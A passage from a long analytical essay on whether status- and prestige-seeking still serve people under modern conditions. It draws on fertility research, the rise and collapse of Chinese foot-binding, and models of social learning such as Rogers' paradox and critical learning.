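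Patel returned to the question in December 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. According to the episode notes, the discussion refers to Byrnes's theory throughout. The theory answers the puzzle in principle, but it is still a sketch. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies.

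### What the rival explanations predict

If Approval Reward drives the wish for prestige, people should care far more about some judges than about others. Byrnes gives the example of 13-year-olds, who copy 17-year-olds and ignore or deliberately defy the standards of 40-year-olds. People should also enjoy approval that has no further use, including approval they only imagine. When someone he admires compliments one of his posts, Byrnes feels an urge to reread it, though he considers rereading it a waste of time. He thinks that as he rereads, he is imagining the admirer's pleasure at each paragraph.

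The theory also predicts that people will differ in how much they want prestige. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes observes that innate drives vary in strength from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does, whereas nearly everyone learns useful tricks such as scratching an itch with their fingernails. He notes that the drive to feel liked or admired seems to be missing in some psychopaths. In *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to*, he adds that a certain type of sociopath should care very little about prestige but may still strongly want dominance.

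This evidence is suggestive at best, because people also differ in the strategies they learn. Byrnes also allows that someone without the drive might seek prestige as a means to something else, so a sociopath with a distinguished career would not refute his account. A better test would be whether such a person loses interest in admiration once it stops being useful.

Jacob Cannell thinks people seek status because it brings "empowerment", meaning influence over the future, and not because they have a basic drive for it. On his view, respected people tend to get their way, so anyone who can learn and plan has a reason to seek respect, and genes don't have to specify a social desire. This would explain why people adapt so well to new markers of status, since they would pursue whatever brings influence locally.

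Cannell's view implies that people should be equally happy to have influence without admiration, and should stop caring about admiration that brings no influence. Byrnes's rereading doesn't fit this well, and neither does the embarrassment people feel in front of strangers they will never meet again. A defender could say these are habits formed in situations where respect was useful. But acquired rewards usually stop motivating people when they lead to nothing else, so on this view a forum expert whose reputation never brings any influence should gradually lose interest in it. The two theories could also both be partly right, if selection favoured the drive because it brought influence but the brain rewards approval.

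Sceptics doubt that "status" explains anything, because it can be used to explain opposite choices. If a man sees his friends instead of working late, we can say that popularity raises his status, and if he works late, we can say that promotion does. Defenders of the concept answer that it still narrows the possibilities, because only a few of the things he could do would raise his status at all. This reply holds only if we can say beforehand which things those are.

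One sceptic says that learning that grooming is a mark of status in some primates did not create any desire for grooming. The sceptic argues that "human status" is just a name for whatever human genes lead people to seek. The example does rule out a drive for status in general, but prestige is defined more narrowly, as respect that other people freely give. Researchers can therefore choose a group, measure whom its members respect and for what, and only then see whether a newcomer starts to pursue those things. The prediction would fail if the newcomer ignored them.

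### Video-game ranks and celebrities

Critics of Tyre point to two cases where the wish for prestige seems to miss its target. Some people put enormous effort into levelling up video-game characters, and others attach themselves from a distance to Taylor Swift or the basketball player LeBron James. Neither seems to bring much real-world benefit, but whether either fails the target test depends on whether anyone's respect is at stake.

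A high rank in an online game can earn respect from other players, and a player who wants that respect has found the target, however little the rank matters outside the game. One of Tyre's defenders makes this point, saying that the drive aims at human status rather than high-class status. Someone who levels up alone and tells nobody is harder to classify. The player may just enjoy improving, in which case the wish for prestige isn't involved. But if the player enjoys imagining admiration from people who will never know or care, the drive has missed its target.

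Byrnes describes a clearer failure in an illustrative conversation based on an eight-year-old he knows. The boy begs Byrnes to watch him beat the boss in a video game. Byrnes says he doesn't care whether the boy wins, gives in and watches, and then says he still doesn't care. The boy beams and thanks him. Byrnes thinks the boy's brain fills in the feelings the boy would have if he were the one watching, so he experiences approval nobody has given. Children usually grow out of this as they learn what other people care about, but Byrnes admits he has a little of the same illusion about readers of his very technical posts.

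Attachment to celebrities mostly involves giving prestige rather than seeking it. In Henrich and Gil-White's account, people defer to experts to get close enough to learn from them. A fan of LeBron James has no prospect of a private lesson, so the tendency to defer may well be misfiring, although the fan can still learn something from watching him play. This is weak evidence about whether people who want prestige for themselves can find it. Fans who want it can get it from other fans by knowing the most about the star.

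Flattery is a more serious problem. Powerful people often surround themselves with flunkies, which Byrnes explains by saying that the boss enjoys approval and the subordinates especially want to please someone important. These subordinates may show the boss great respect but feel very little. Unlike a bluffer who deceives the judges, a boss whom the judges deceive gains no prestige, so the drive fails the target test.

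These failures occur when people misread their judges or only imagine them, which can happen as easily in a familiar village as on a new internet forum. Changes in what people admire do not seem to cause them. As long as newcomers can see whom others respect and get honest reactions, the wish for prestige passes the target test under very different standards, including ones that did not exist when they were born. The drive for sweetness also passes, but it has faced much less change.

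## Sexual desire and status-seeking once births could be planned

People who move to a new place can usually work out what earns respect there. But three changes since the nineteenth century have affected whether that respect still leads to descendants. Nearly all children in rich countries now survive to adulthood, schooling has become long and expensive, and reliable contraception lets people have sex without conceiving.

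Families have shrunk over the same period. Women in most countries once had six or seven children on average. According to *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility* (Mahler, Tertilt and Yum, 2025), the world average had dropped to four by 1980 and is now approaching the replacement level, which is about 2.1 in most rich countries. South Korea's fertility rate was 0.72 in 2023.

The same changes acted on sexual desire, which responds largely to bodily cues, and on the wish for status, which depends on other people's judgements, so we can compare how one drive of each kind fared.

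### Desire without conception

*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes evolved psychological mechanisms as if–then rules that turn a cue into a feeling or an action. The male jewel beetle follows such a crude mating rule that it will try to mate with a beer bottle, because the bottle exaggerates the colour, gloss and size of a female. People are harder to fool, but pornography still arouses them when no partner is present. In an early experiment mentioned in *Adaptive calibration in a world of human universals*, men who had looked at images of very attractive women rated their own partners as less attractive.

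Attraction doesn't depend on whether conception is possible, as Tyre noted, and many couples keep having sex long after menopause. This did little harm to our ancestors' fitness, because sex between fertile adults led to pregnancy often enough. Contraception breaks the link between sex and pregnancy, much as artificial sweetener breaks the link between sweetness and energy. Desire still leads to sex, but the number of births now depends largely on whether people decide to have children, which depends on what else they want from life.

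Modern contraceptives are probably not the main reason families shrank. In most of today's rich countries, the fall from more than six children to fewer than three began in the late nineteenth century. Mahler and colleagues report that researchers usually give the most weight to rising returns to education, and think modern birth control helped people have the smaller families they already wanted. Bailey's (2025) review of the American record, *Economics of Childbearing*, gives contraception a larger role and reports that economic models explain childbearing better once they include access to contraception and abortion. Both could be right, since contraception can prevent many births without being the reason people want fewer children.

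### What status was worth before birth control

The most useful baseline is von Rueden and Jaeggi's *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (2016), which pooled 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. They left out industrial societies to limit the influence of contraception, modern medicine and small-family norms. The studies measured men's status by physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. Their measures of reproductive success included births, surviving children and number of wives.

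The overall correlation was 0.19, so status accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in reproductive success. For other primates, the correlation between male rank and mating success was 0.80. (Both are transformed correlations, and 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66.) The human figure pools several outcomes, but it was similarly low for mating success alone, at 0.20 in polygynous societies, where some men have several wives, and 0.13 in monogamous ones.

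Even a weak link can matter to natural selection over many generations, so the result is consistent with an evolved desire for status. The correlation was similar among foragers (0.18), people who tend small gardens with simple tools (0.17) and farmers with ploughs (0.18). It was higher among herders (0.29), but that figure is based on only 15 results. The correlation also varied little between studies that measured strength, hunting, wealth or influence.

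This is some of the best evidence that a drive with a socially defined target can keep its function while the content of the target changes. But the drive did not serve that function in every community. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, while Waorani warriors did not, although the two peoples live in similar ways.

The evidence measures prestige imperfectly. Only political influence comes close to status itself, and the other measures capture things that tend to bring it. A large man may owe his standing to fear as well as respect. The analysis also covers only men, for whom status brought more births and partners but did little to keep children alive. Men who could marry several wives had an obvious way to turn status into children, but monogamy and access to contraception remove much of that advantage.

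### The modern record

Skirbekk's *Fertility trends by social status* compares records from several centuries and many parts of the world. It finds that as birth rates fall, people with high incomes or high social class go from having more children than others to having fewer, or about the same number. More education has gone with smaller families since the early twentieth century, when the records on education begin. *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* notes that researchers have not agreed on why high status stopped going with larger families. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* describes numerous studies that are exceptions to the older pattern. In these, wealth and status had no link with fertility or a negative one, especially in populations drawn into market economies.

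*The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk, 2022) complicates this picture with more recent data from tax and birth registers for people born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970. Kolk added up each person's income over their working life. Most earlier studies had used income at a single age, which can mislead because a future surgeon may earn little at 25 and a new mother may earn little for a few years.

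Men with the lowest lifetime incomes averaged fewer than 1.5 children by age 50, while men with higher incomes averaged well over 2. The average rose across the whole income scale, reaching nearly 2.5 at the top for men born in 1950 and 1960. Much of the difference came from poorer men who had no children.

For women, the pattern reversed over time. Among those born in 1940, women with higher incomes tended to have fewer children. Among those born in 1960, women with the lowest incomes had the fewest children, and those somewhat above the middle had the most. The reversal depends partly on what counts as income, because the Swedish state pays child allowances and parental leave mostly to mothers. Kolk's *Income and fertility* reports that the link between labour earnings alone and number of children turned positive only for the youngest women in the data.

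There are signs of the male pattern outside Sweden. In American census data from the Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich*, income explained 2.5 percent of the variation in whether men born around 1900 had ever married, and about 20 percent for men born in 1973. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction* found that across 23 nations, income partly offset the lower fertility of crowded places, more so for men than for women. American women seem to differ from Swedish women. The Institute for Family Studies' *Whose Money* reports that in 2014, American women with higher incomes were less likely to have children and more likely to divorce. Sweden's generous support for working parents may explain the difference, and Kolk warns that many of the findings may not apply to other countries.

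### Do small families pay off later?

Having few children could still increase fitness if it gave those children such an advantage that they left more descendants. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this with nearly 14,000 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to trace their descendants up to 2009.

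Because the youngest generations were incomplete, the researchers estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given that person's age, sex and number of children so far. They then weighted the estimate by how closely the descendant was related to the original cohort member:

W = Σ (1/2)^g × v

W is the cohort member's estimated long-term fitness, v is the descendant's expected number of further children, and g is the number of generations separating the two people. A child counts for one half, a grandchild for one quarter, and so on.

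Growing up in a small family was associated with better school marks, a higher chance of attending university and higher income. Some of this benefit reached the original parents' great-grandchildren, and it was largest in families that already had high status. But small families did not produce more descendants in later generations. W rose almost linearly with the number of children a cohort member had, well beyond the average of 1.7, with no sign that a moderate number was best.

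So smaller families raised their descendants' status but had fewer descendants. *When parental care hurts*, a 2025 review, describes similar results from several other rich populations. The mathematical models in which small families eventually leave more descendants are coherent, but they don't describe the populations that researchers have been able to follow.

### How these findings fit together

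Skirbekk's negative trend, Kolk's positive one and the Uppsala result can all be true, partly because income, education and prestige are different things. The owner of a haulage firm may have a high income and little schooling, while a poet whom other poets revere may be poor. Education and income can therefore have opposite links with fertility in the same country. In recent Nordic generations, the link between education and fertility has become positive for men and roughly neutral for women, but the Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility Decline Is Broad-Based Across Education Levels* reports that college-educated American women still have fewer children at every age. None of these studies measured how respected people were.

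Richer people can also have more children than poorer people in the same country while its overall birth rate falls. Suppose the richer half of a population averages six children and the poorer half five, and a century later the averages are 2.1 and 1.5. The richer half's lead has grown from 20 to 40 percent, although its families are about a third of their former size. Kolk's data show a gap of this kind within Sweden, which is compatible with low fertility in the country as a whole.

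Children and marriage also affect income. Mothers often lose earnings after a birth, while fathers may work harder and get better treatment from employers. Men with good prospects may find partners more easily, and a third factor such as health could increase both income and the chance of having children. Kolk measures who has more children and does not claim that a pay rise would cause a birth.

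Unlike Kolk's study, the Uppsala study examined how a small family affects later generations, but their findings agree fairly well where they overlap. Men from high-status Uppsala families had more children than other men, largely because fewer of them remained childless.

A more important difficulty for judging the drive is that all these studies compare people who have status with people who lack it, whereas the drive is the desire for status. Someone who spends twenty years seeking promotion and fails will be counted as a person with low income and few children. And if wanting status reduced everyone's fertility by the same proportion, comparing rich and poor people within a country couldn't reveal the reduction.

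### Kaplan: status-seeking now costs births

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed in 1996 that the desire for status does have this drawback. Goodman and colleagues summarize his account, in which selection made people want wealth and status and weigh these against how many children they have. That worked well because, until recently, wealth and status closely predicted whether children would survive and reproduce.

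The return on investing in each child changed. In a subsistence economy, food and training help a child only up to a point, after which parents do better to have another child. In a modern labour market, further schooling keeps raising a child's income, and at high levels each extra year may bring a larger gain than the one before. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* points out that children also cost more because they no longer work for the family and relatives who might have helped raise them often live elsewhere. Almost every child now survives and few adults are too poor to reproduce, so additional status no longer increases the number of descendants much, though parents still respond to it as if it did.

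The Uppsala results fit this account well, including the larger benefit of small families among people who already had high status. But they don't show that a wish for status motivated the parents, who may simply have wanted their children to be educated or live comfortably. State-provided basic schooling could also explain the larger benefit among high-status families, if family size mainly affects who gets extras such as private tuition.

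Lim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Desire for social status affects marital and reproductive attitudes*, tested the motive more directly. In two experiments with 719 people, they activated participants' desire for status and then asked about family preferences. Participants tended to prefer having fewer children, which predicted a preference for marrying and starting a family later. This is the closest evidence we have on wanting status rather than having it, but preferences stated in an experiment can differ greatly from actual decisions about having children.

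Economists have studied a similar mechanism in which parents care how their children's education compares with that of other children. Suppose a couple can spend 12 units on children and considers 3 per child sufficient, so they can afford four children. If the neighbours spend 6 per child and the couple wants to keep up, they can afford only two. Once every family does this, spending per child has doubled but each child's rank is unchanged. No family takes into account the pressure its spending puts on others.

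*Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) models this process and fits the model to South Korea, where parents spend heavily on private tutoring. In the model, fertility would be 28 percent higher without the pressure to keep up. The same percentage increase would raise the 2023 rate of 0.72 to about 0.92, still less than half the replacement level. So most of the shortfall must have other causes, even in the country where the theory fits best.

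Evidence from other countries is more tentative. Mahler and colleagues found lower fertility in rich countries where parents worry more about education and put more effort into parenting. Within the United States, birth rates were lower in regions with stronger competition for college places. They were also lower in counties with more friendships across income levels, which the researchers treat as a sign that parents compare themselves with richer families. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim to establish cause. Friendships with richer people could affect family size in other ways, for example by helping women find better jobs.

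In *Discussion of “Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility”*, the economist David Weil (2025) questions whether an educational arms race explains low fertility. He points out that Canada's fertility rate is only 1.26 although its universities do not form a steep hierarchy. In the United States, fertility since 2008 has fallen equally among women with and without four-year degrees, and public four-year colleges accept 78 percent of applicants on average. There is little sign of an arms race in these figures. Parents could be competing over something other than college places, but researchers would then need to identify and measure it.

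Yong and colleagues suggest that competition extends further because people now compare themselves with a far larger and more selective set of others, including strangers who display ideal homes and children online. They predict that people who see more of these displays will want fewer children than others with the same resources, and that some will keep pursuing status after it stops helping them find a partner or raise a family. These predictions have not yet been confirmed, but they would distinguish the theory from one based only on housing costs or wages.

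### Hanson: people mistake wealth for rank

In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that people misjudge their own status. Our ancestors had to evolve some way of estimating their rank in a large community. Before the industrial revolution, large differences in average wealth between societies did not last long, so a person who was well off for many years was probably well off compared with others. Hanson suggests that the brain therefore infers rank from absolute wealth, and that as whole societies grew rich, nearly everyone began to feel like a member of the elite.

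Someone near the top of an ancient society might delay having children, or invest heavily in a few, for a chance that they or their children would become a king or queen and leave many descendants. Hanson thinks fertility is lower today because modern people follow the same strategy, though they never become kings or queens. He thinks this mistake also helps explain longer lives, less violence and more years at school.

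The theory needs an extra assumption, which Hanson added in 2023 after a suggestion from the writer Richard Hanania. If feeling rich made people postpone children indefinitely, real kings would have postponed them too. So some further cue, which modern people must lack, must have signaled to kings that it was time to have many children. Hanson suggests that the cue could be local dominance, such as having people nearby who take your orders.

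Kolk found that the richest Swedish men have larger families than the poorest, which is hard for this theory to explain. If greater wealth makes people feel closer to the top and delay children, the richest men should have smaller families. Hanson could reply that high earners often manage other people and so receive the missing cue, or that the poorest men want children but can't find partners. Both replies are plausible, and researchers could test them by comparing managers with equally rich people who don't manage anyone.

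Trends over time are also less regular than the theory suggests. In a group of mostly eastern European and German-speaking countries, average fertility rose from 1.31 in 2000 to 1.55 in 2022, even as most of them became richer. The University of Mannheim's *Competition between parents lowers birth rate* reports more children in rural regions where parents compare less, even at similar incomes. This favours comparison over absolute wealth as the explanation, although rural areas differ in other ways, such as the cost of a large home.

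Rich people also may not feel high in rank. Yong and colleagues cite studies in which feelings of inferiority did not consistently match people's actual economic position, and argue that constant exposure to extreme success makes even comfortable people feel that they are falling behind. Hanson's theory instead requires rich people to overestimate their rank. A survey could help decide between the two accounts by asking people where they think they rank in their country, comparing their answers with their actual rank, and tracking how many children they have. If Hanson is right, people who overestimate their rank should have fewer children than equally rich people who judge it correctly.

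### If people admired large families

Weil also asks why parents don't compete over how many children they have. If they did, status-seeking would raise birth rates. A theory that it lowers them therefore has to explain why people admire schooling and careers more than large families.

What earns respect can change within a generation, but sexual attraction will not start tracking whether conception is possible because a community decides that it should. Yong and colleagues suggest that giving parenthood more recognition could make people more willing to start families. Status-seeking could thus regain its link with descendants without any change in human nature. But a community need not admire whatever maximizes descendants, and people have good reasons to value other things.

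Recent work suggests that rich societies have moved the other way. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025) concludes that short-term changes in income and prices can't explain the decline, and attributes it to a broad shift in adults' priorities away from parenthood. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, emphasizes women's greater autonomy and a conflict between what men and women want. Women often gain more than men from abandoning traditional roles, so when men seem unlikely to change, some women with careers have no children and others delay until it is too late. Neither explanation requires status competition, though changes in what people respect could be part of both. Status competition probably contributes to low fertility, more so in East Asia than elsewhere.

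On the function test, status-seeking, the socially defined drive, has at best a partial advantage. Sexual desire no longer ensures births unless people also choose to have children. Swedish men with higher incomes still tend to have more children, but it is uncertain whether wanting status leads people to have more children or fewer than they otherwise would.

The welfare results are better for sexual desire than for status-seeking. Many people are glad of contraception, whereas competition over children's status can leave parents spending more without improving anyone's rank. Weil doubts that this spending is pure waste, because children may learn something useful from extra tuition. However, *When parental care hurts* describes research linking excessive parental involvement to difficulty with emotional intimacy in adulthood. It suggests that such involvement may also make the children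 less likely to become parents, though few researchers have tested this.

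## Foot-binding: when a community's standard does harm

Competition over schooling takes money from parents and some free time from children, but a community's standards can do much more harm. For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet to keep them small. Small feet showed that a girl came from a respectable family, and many parents believed she could not marry well without them.

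### What binding did to girls

Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, describes how binding began when a girl was about six to eight. An older woman, usually her mother, bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped the foot in a tight bandage worn day and night. The aim was a bowed, pointed foot about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful. Binding could cause ulcers, gangrene and paralysis, and Mackie cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died. Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, describe milder methods in some regions that folded the toes under without breaking the arch.

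The damage lasted for life. SF Museum reports that researchers in the 1990s studied a random sample of 193 older women in Beijing and found deformities from binding in 38 percent of those aged 80 or over.

The custom probably began among palace dancers around the tenth century. It spread to the court, then to the upper classes and much of the population. Over time, the ideal foot became so small that dancing was impossible. By 1835, between 50 and 80 percent of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place. Bossen and Gates estimate that nearly 200 million girls grew up with bound feet in the nineteenth century, though they warn that any such number involves a lot of guesswork. China's Manchu rulers tried to ban binding in 1665 and again in 1847, but failed both times.

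Foot-binding then ended, in some places very fast. Mackie's best-known figures come from Tinghsien (Ding County, now the city of Dingzhou), then a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing. The proportion of women with bound feet fell from 99 percent of those born in 1889 to 94 percent of those born in 1899 and zero of those born in 1919. Big Think's *How to Change Society* makes clear that these are years of birth, so many older women there still had bound feet in 1919. Since mothers usually began binding when a girl was about seven, the custom must have collapsed there between roughly 1906 and the mid-1920s.

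The share of adult women in Taiwan with bound feet fell from 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*. A fall that large among adults in fifteen years means that many women also took off bindings they had worn since childhood. Families in some inland villages were still binding girls' feet in the 1930s, so the change took a generation in any one place but about half a century across China.

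### Why no family could stop alone

Mackie explains foot-binding as a convention, a practice that each person follows because everyone else does. Driving on one side of the road is the usual example. Sweden's switch from the left to the right in 1967 worked because all drivers switched on the same morning. Anyone who had switched alone, to show that the right was better, would have risked a crash.

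In Mackie's account, parents faced the same problem with marriage. As long as men's families expected a respectable bride to have bound feet, parents who did not bind their daughter's feet risked leaving her without a husband. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese considered binding useless but felt obliged to do it for a proper marriage.

Mackie traces the convention to the imperial palace, where binding would have stopped an emperor's many consorts from running away or meeting other men. Families who hoped to place a daughter there copied it, and families one rank below copied them. This origin is partly speculation, but the custom could survive without its original purpose. Mackie compares it to a theatre in which the tallest people, in the front row, stand up to see better, so everyone behind them has to stand too. If the people in front later leave, the others may keep standing,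 because anyone who sits down alone sees nothing.

If this is right, persuading families one at a time should achieve little. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because it guaranteed that unbound girls would have men to marry. A Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

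An invented example shows how pledges could work. Suppose 100 families marry among themselves, and a family acting alone benefits from ending binding only once 60 others have stopped. A group of 40 would be better off if they all stopped together, even with fewer marriage partners. Once 40 have pledged, each new member gives the others more choice of marriage partners, so they have a reason to recruit. They also tell other families about the harm binding does and about countries where nobody practises it. If this lowers the number needed from 60 to 35, the 40 who have already stopped are enough for the other families to follow without pledging.

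Mackie's most direct evidence that people can get trapped like this concerns a different practice, female genital cutting. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60 percent of the women thought it should be abolished, but 66 percent planned to have it done to their daughters. Mackie later learned that villages in Senegal had independently invented the pledge method and used it successfully against cutting. That makes the mechanism credible, but doesn't establish that it ended foot-binding in Chinese villages.

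### Spinning and factory cloth

Bossen and Gates interviewed an eighty-year-old woman in Shaanxi whose story fits more than one explanation for foot-binding. When she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field and told her they were so big that no family would want her. The mother then made her walk home, sit down and spin thread. She also spun for neighbours, who paid in money or steamed bread.

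Bossen and Gates, who interviewed about 1,800 elderly village women, give more weight to the spinning. Bossen told CNN (2017) that binding lasted because it kept young girls sitting still at boring work for many hours a day. Girls started to spin at six or seven, about the age when their mothers bound their feet. On this account, mothers stopped binding feet when cheap factory cloth made the girls' handwork worthless.

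*Economic correlates of footbinding* tested the idea with interviews of more than 7,000 women from inland provinces, 57 percent of whom had their feet bound at some point. In Sichuan, girls who made goods for sale were 1.05 times as likely as other girls to have bound feet, and in the other provinces they were 1.24 times as likely. Whether a girl had heard of a ban on binding made no difference. Melissa Brown, who worked on the study, suggested to the Harvard Gazette (2018) that binding ended in the countryside because a new road or railway brought in cheap goods, not because of social pressure.

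These differences are smaller than we would expect if girls' work was the main reason for binding. The 1.24 figure is also uncertain, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers repeatedly resampled their data. Having a mother with bound feet was a stronger predictor of binding. Although commercial spinners produced more thread per day than girls who spun only for their own households, girls with bound feet did not generally produce more than girls without. The encyclopedia article *Bound feet* adds that Shepherd (2018) found no connection between handicrafts and binding in Hebei, the province that includes Tinghsien.

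The interviews also provide some evidence against Mackie's account. For most of these women, binding made no significant difference to whether they married or whether they married into a richer family. But they grew up while the custom was collapsing, and in places where nearly every girl had bound feet, there were few girls with unbound feet to compare them with. Parents could also have kept binding because they expected unbound feet to hurt a daughter's marriage prospects, even if that penalty had become small or imaginary. Many of the women still believed that bound feet led to a better marriage.

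Mackie saw some of Gates's early results, which showed that villagers rarely remembered any campaign against binding. He replied that the campaigns could have reached them through the example of the elite, and that families had openly weighed a better marriage against their need for a daughter's heavy labour. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) finds support for both considerations in archival data. Binding was more common where men had better chances of rising in society, which increased competition for husbands, and less common where losing women's labour cost more.

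Factory cloth probably explains better than the campaigns do when inland villages stopped binding feet. It is hard to choose between the two explanations for the coastal cities, because mills and campaigns arrived there in the same years and nobody surveyed the families at the time. Both could be true, since a family had less reason to bind if it no longer needed the thread or if its neighbours had stopped.

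### The same motive with the opposite result

Mackie quotes a Ming dynasty saying that parents who care about their children should not go easy on a daughter's feet or a son's studies. The wish for a daughter to be respected and marry well probably changed little between 1890 and 1920, but it led mothers in Tinghsien to bind their daughters' feet in 1890 and to leave them unbound a generation later. Faceless Bureaucrat's *The end of footbinding in Chinese* (2022) summarizes the philosopher Kwame Appiah's argument that bound feet came to look old-fashioned when people wanted China to be modern, and so began to harm a woman's marriage prospects.

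The taste for sweets can't reverse as the preference for bound feet did. After nearly seven years of rationing, British shoppers still wanted as many sweets as they could get. But the flexibility that let Chinese families abandon binding so quickly had also let them adopt it, and wanting respect didn't help them see that the standard was bad.

Parents who sought respect through binding usually gained it, so the drive passed the target test both before and after the change. The result of the function test is less clear. Binding could increase a family's chance of having grandchildren if an unbound daughter might never marry, even though daughters in every family would have been healthier if all families had stopped. The drive clearly failed the welfare test, and did so for centuries.

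The reversal's value as evidence about socially defined targets depends on why it happened. If Mackie or Appiah is right, people's behaviour followed a change in what others respected. If Bossen and Gates are right, mothers mainly responded to the price of thread, and the speed of the reversal is weaker evidence that a drive for respect adapts well.

### Copying works only if somebody checks

Biologists have used simple models to find when following other people is better than following a fixed rule. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagines a species whose world is always in one of two states, with one behaviour suited to each. The right behaviour adds b to an animal's basic fitness w, and the wrong one subtracts b. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u, after which both states are equally likely.

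Some animals find out the state of the world for themselves, at a cost of c times b. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which costs nothing in the simplest version. If p is the share of copiers, the average fitness of each type is

individual learner: w + b(1 − c)

copier: w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Rogers plots these for w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8. An individual learner always has a fitness of 1.1. The first copier has a fitness of 1.2, because everyone it might copy has recently learned directly from the environment. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy one another and their information gets older. Natural selection favours copying until about 56 percent of the population copies. At that point both types have a fitness of 1.1, so the population is no fitter on average than it was without copying.

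In this model, fitness would fall to 1.0 if everyone copied. That is no better than following a fixed rule, since an animal that always did the same thing would be right half the time and also average 1.0.

Rogers notes that if the world changes slowly enough, selection favours a fixed rule over any kind of learning. Heavy reliance on copying also needs a fairly stable world. For 90 percent of the population to copy while behaviour still matched the environment closely (a correlation of 0.9), the environment could change only about once every 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

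The model suits problems such as what to eat or how to farm, where the right answer doesn't depend on what the neighbours do. Rogers warns that it is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, and foot-binding shows why. An individual learner who checked whether natural feet were better for a daughter would have found that they made it easier for her to walk but harder for her to marry.

### Prestige traits that run away

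People copy selectively. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory of cultural evolution, studied what happens when people prefer to copy someone successful. As Meskill (2009) summarizes their reasoning, working out which of a village headman's habits made him successful takes effort, so it is easier to copy many of them. Useful habits spread this way, but so do useless ones.

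This can turn into a runaway process, which Richerson and Boyd, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, compare to the evolution of the peacock's tail. If people admire those who display some trait, the admired people attract more imitators, who copy both the trait and the taste for it. As the taste spreads, a more extreme version of the trait earns more admiration, and the next generation starts from there. The trait doesn't have to be useful for anything else at any stage. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* describes the general pattern as a trait and a preference that reinforce each other across generations.

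Foot-binding looks much like this kind of runaway process, since it spread down from the elite and the ideal foot shrank over time. But Mackie explains the shrinking a little differently. In his account, families competed for a limited number of good marriages, so a girl needed smaller feet than the other girls. A family could compete this way without admiring small feet. Both processes push a standard away from what is good for people, but a change in taste would stop only the runaway process.

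### Copying first and testing afterwards

Rogers's result depends on each animal being either a copier or an individual learner for life. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added a third type, the critical learner, which copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. Critical learners always do better than pure copiers and usually better than pure individual learners. Once common, they resist being displaced by the other types unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

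*Rogers' paradox* reports a simulation of 1,000 individuals over 200 generations. Critical learners took over almost the whole population, and its average fitness rose above that of a population of individual learners, so this time learning from others did make the species fitter.

In the simulation, a critical learner who has copied the wrong behaviour always notices. Parents in Tinghsien could not tell so easily. Many Chinese believed that binding was good for health and fertility, and Mackie calls beliefs like this self-enforcing, because testing them would risk too much. A single family could test the belief only by leaving a daughter's feet unbound and seeing what became of her. Even then, the result could have misled them, since she might do badly only because the other girls' feet were bound. Families needed to run the test together, and the pledge societies let them do so.

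*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval is often an easy and safe substitute for trial and error, because a scolded child can learn to avoid a poisonous mushroom without eating it. This depends on the adult's interests roughly matching the child's. Most mothers who bound their daughters' feet presumably wanted them to have good lives, but good intentions could not make up for having no experience of a community in which women with natural feet were respected.

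### How far a standard can drift

An invented illustration shows how checking and drift combine. Measure how far a community's standard is from what is actually good for people, and call this distance the error. In each generation, people notice some of the harm and close a fraction a of the gap. Fashion or competition then pushes the standard away again by an amount d, so that

new error = (1 − a) × old error + d

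The error stops changing when it reaches d/a, where the correction equals the push. With a = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the error of a standard that starts out perfect is 0.1 after one generation and 0.18 after two, and eventually settles at 0.5.

A fixed proxy that was also perfect at the start never drifts, so its error is the distance the world has shifted since then. It does better than the settled standard if that distance is less than 0.5, and worse if the distance is greater and people have had time to adjust. If the world suddenly moves 2 units further away from a standard whose error is already 0.5, the standard is off by 2.5 and the fixed proxy by 2. The standard's error then falls to 2.1 after one generation and 1.78 after two, so it takes two generations to become more accurate than the fixed proxy.

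If nobody checks, a is zero and the error grows by 0.1 every generation without limit. The standard eventually becomes worse than the fixed proxy, unless the world happens to move in the same direction. Foot-binding was close to this case for centuries, although there is a physical limit to how small a foot can be.

The illustration also uses a constant rate of correction, but the rate in Tinghsien changed abruptly. At a = 0.2, about half of an error would remain after three generations, even if nothing pushed the standard away again. Tinghsien abandoned binding completely in about twenty years, after centuries in which almost nobody had stopped. So a was near zero for most of the custom's history there and near 1 for a single generation.

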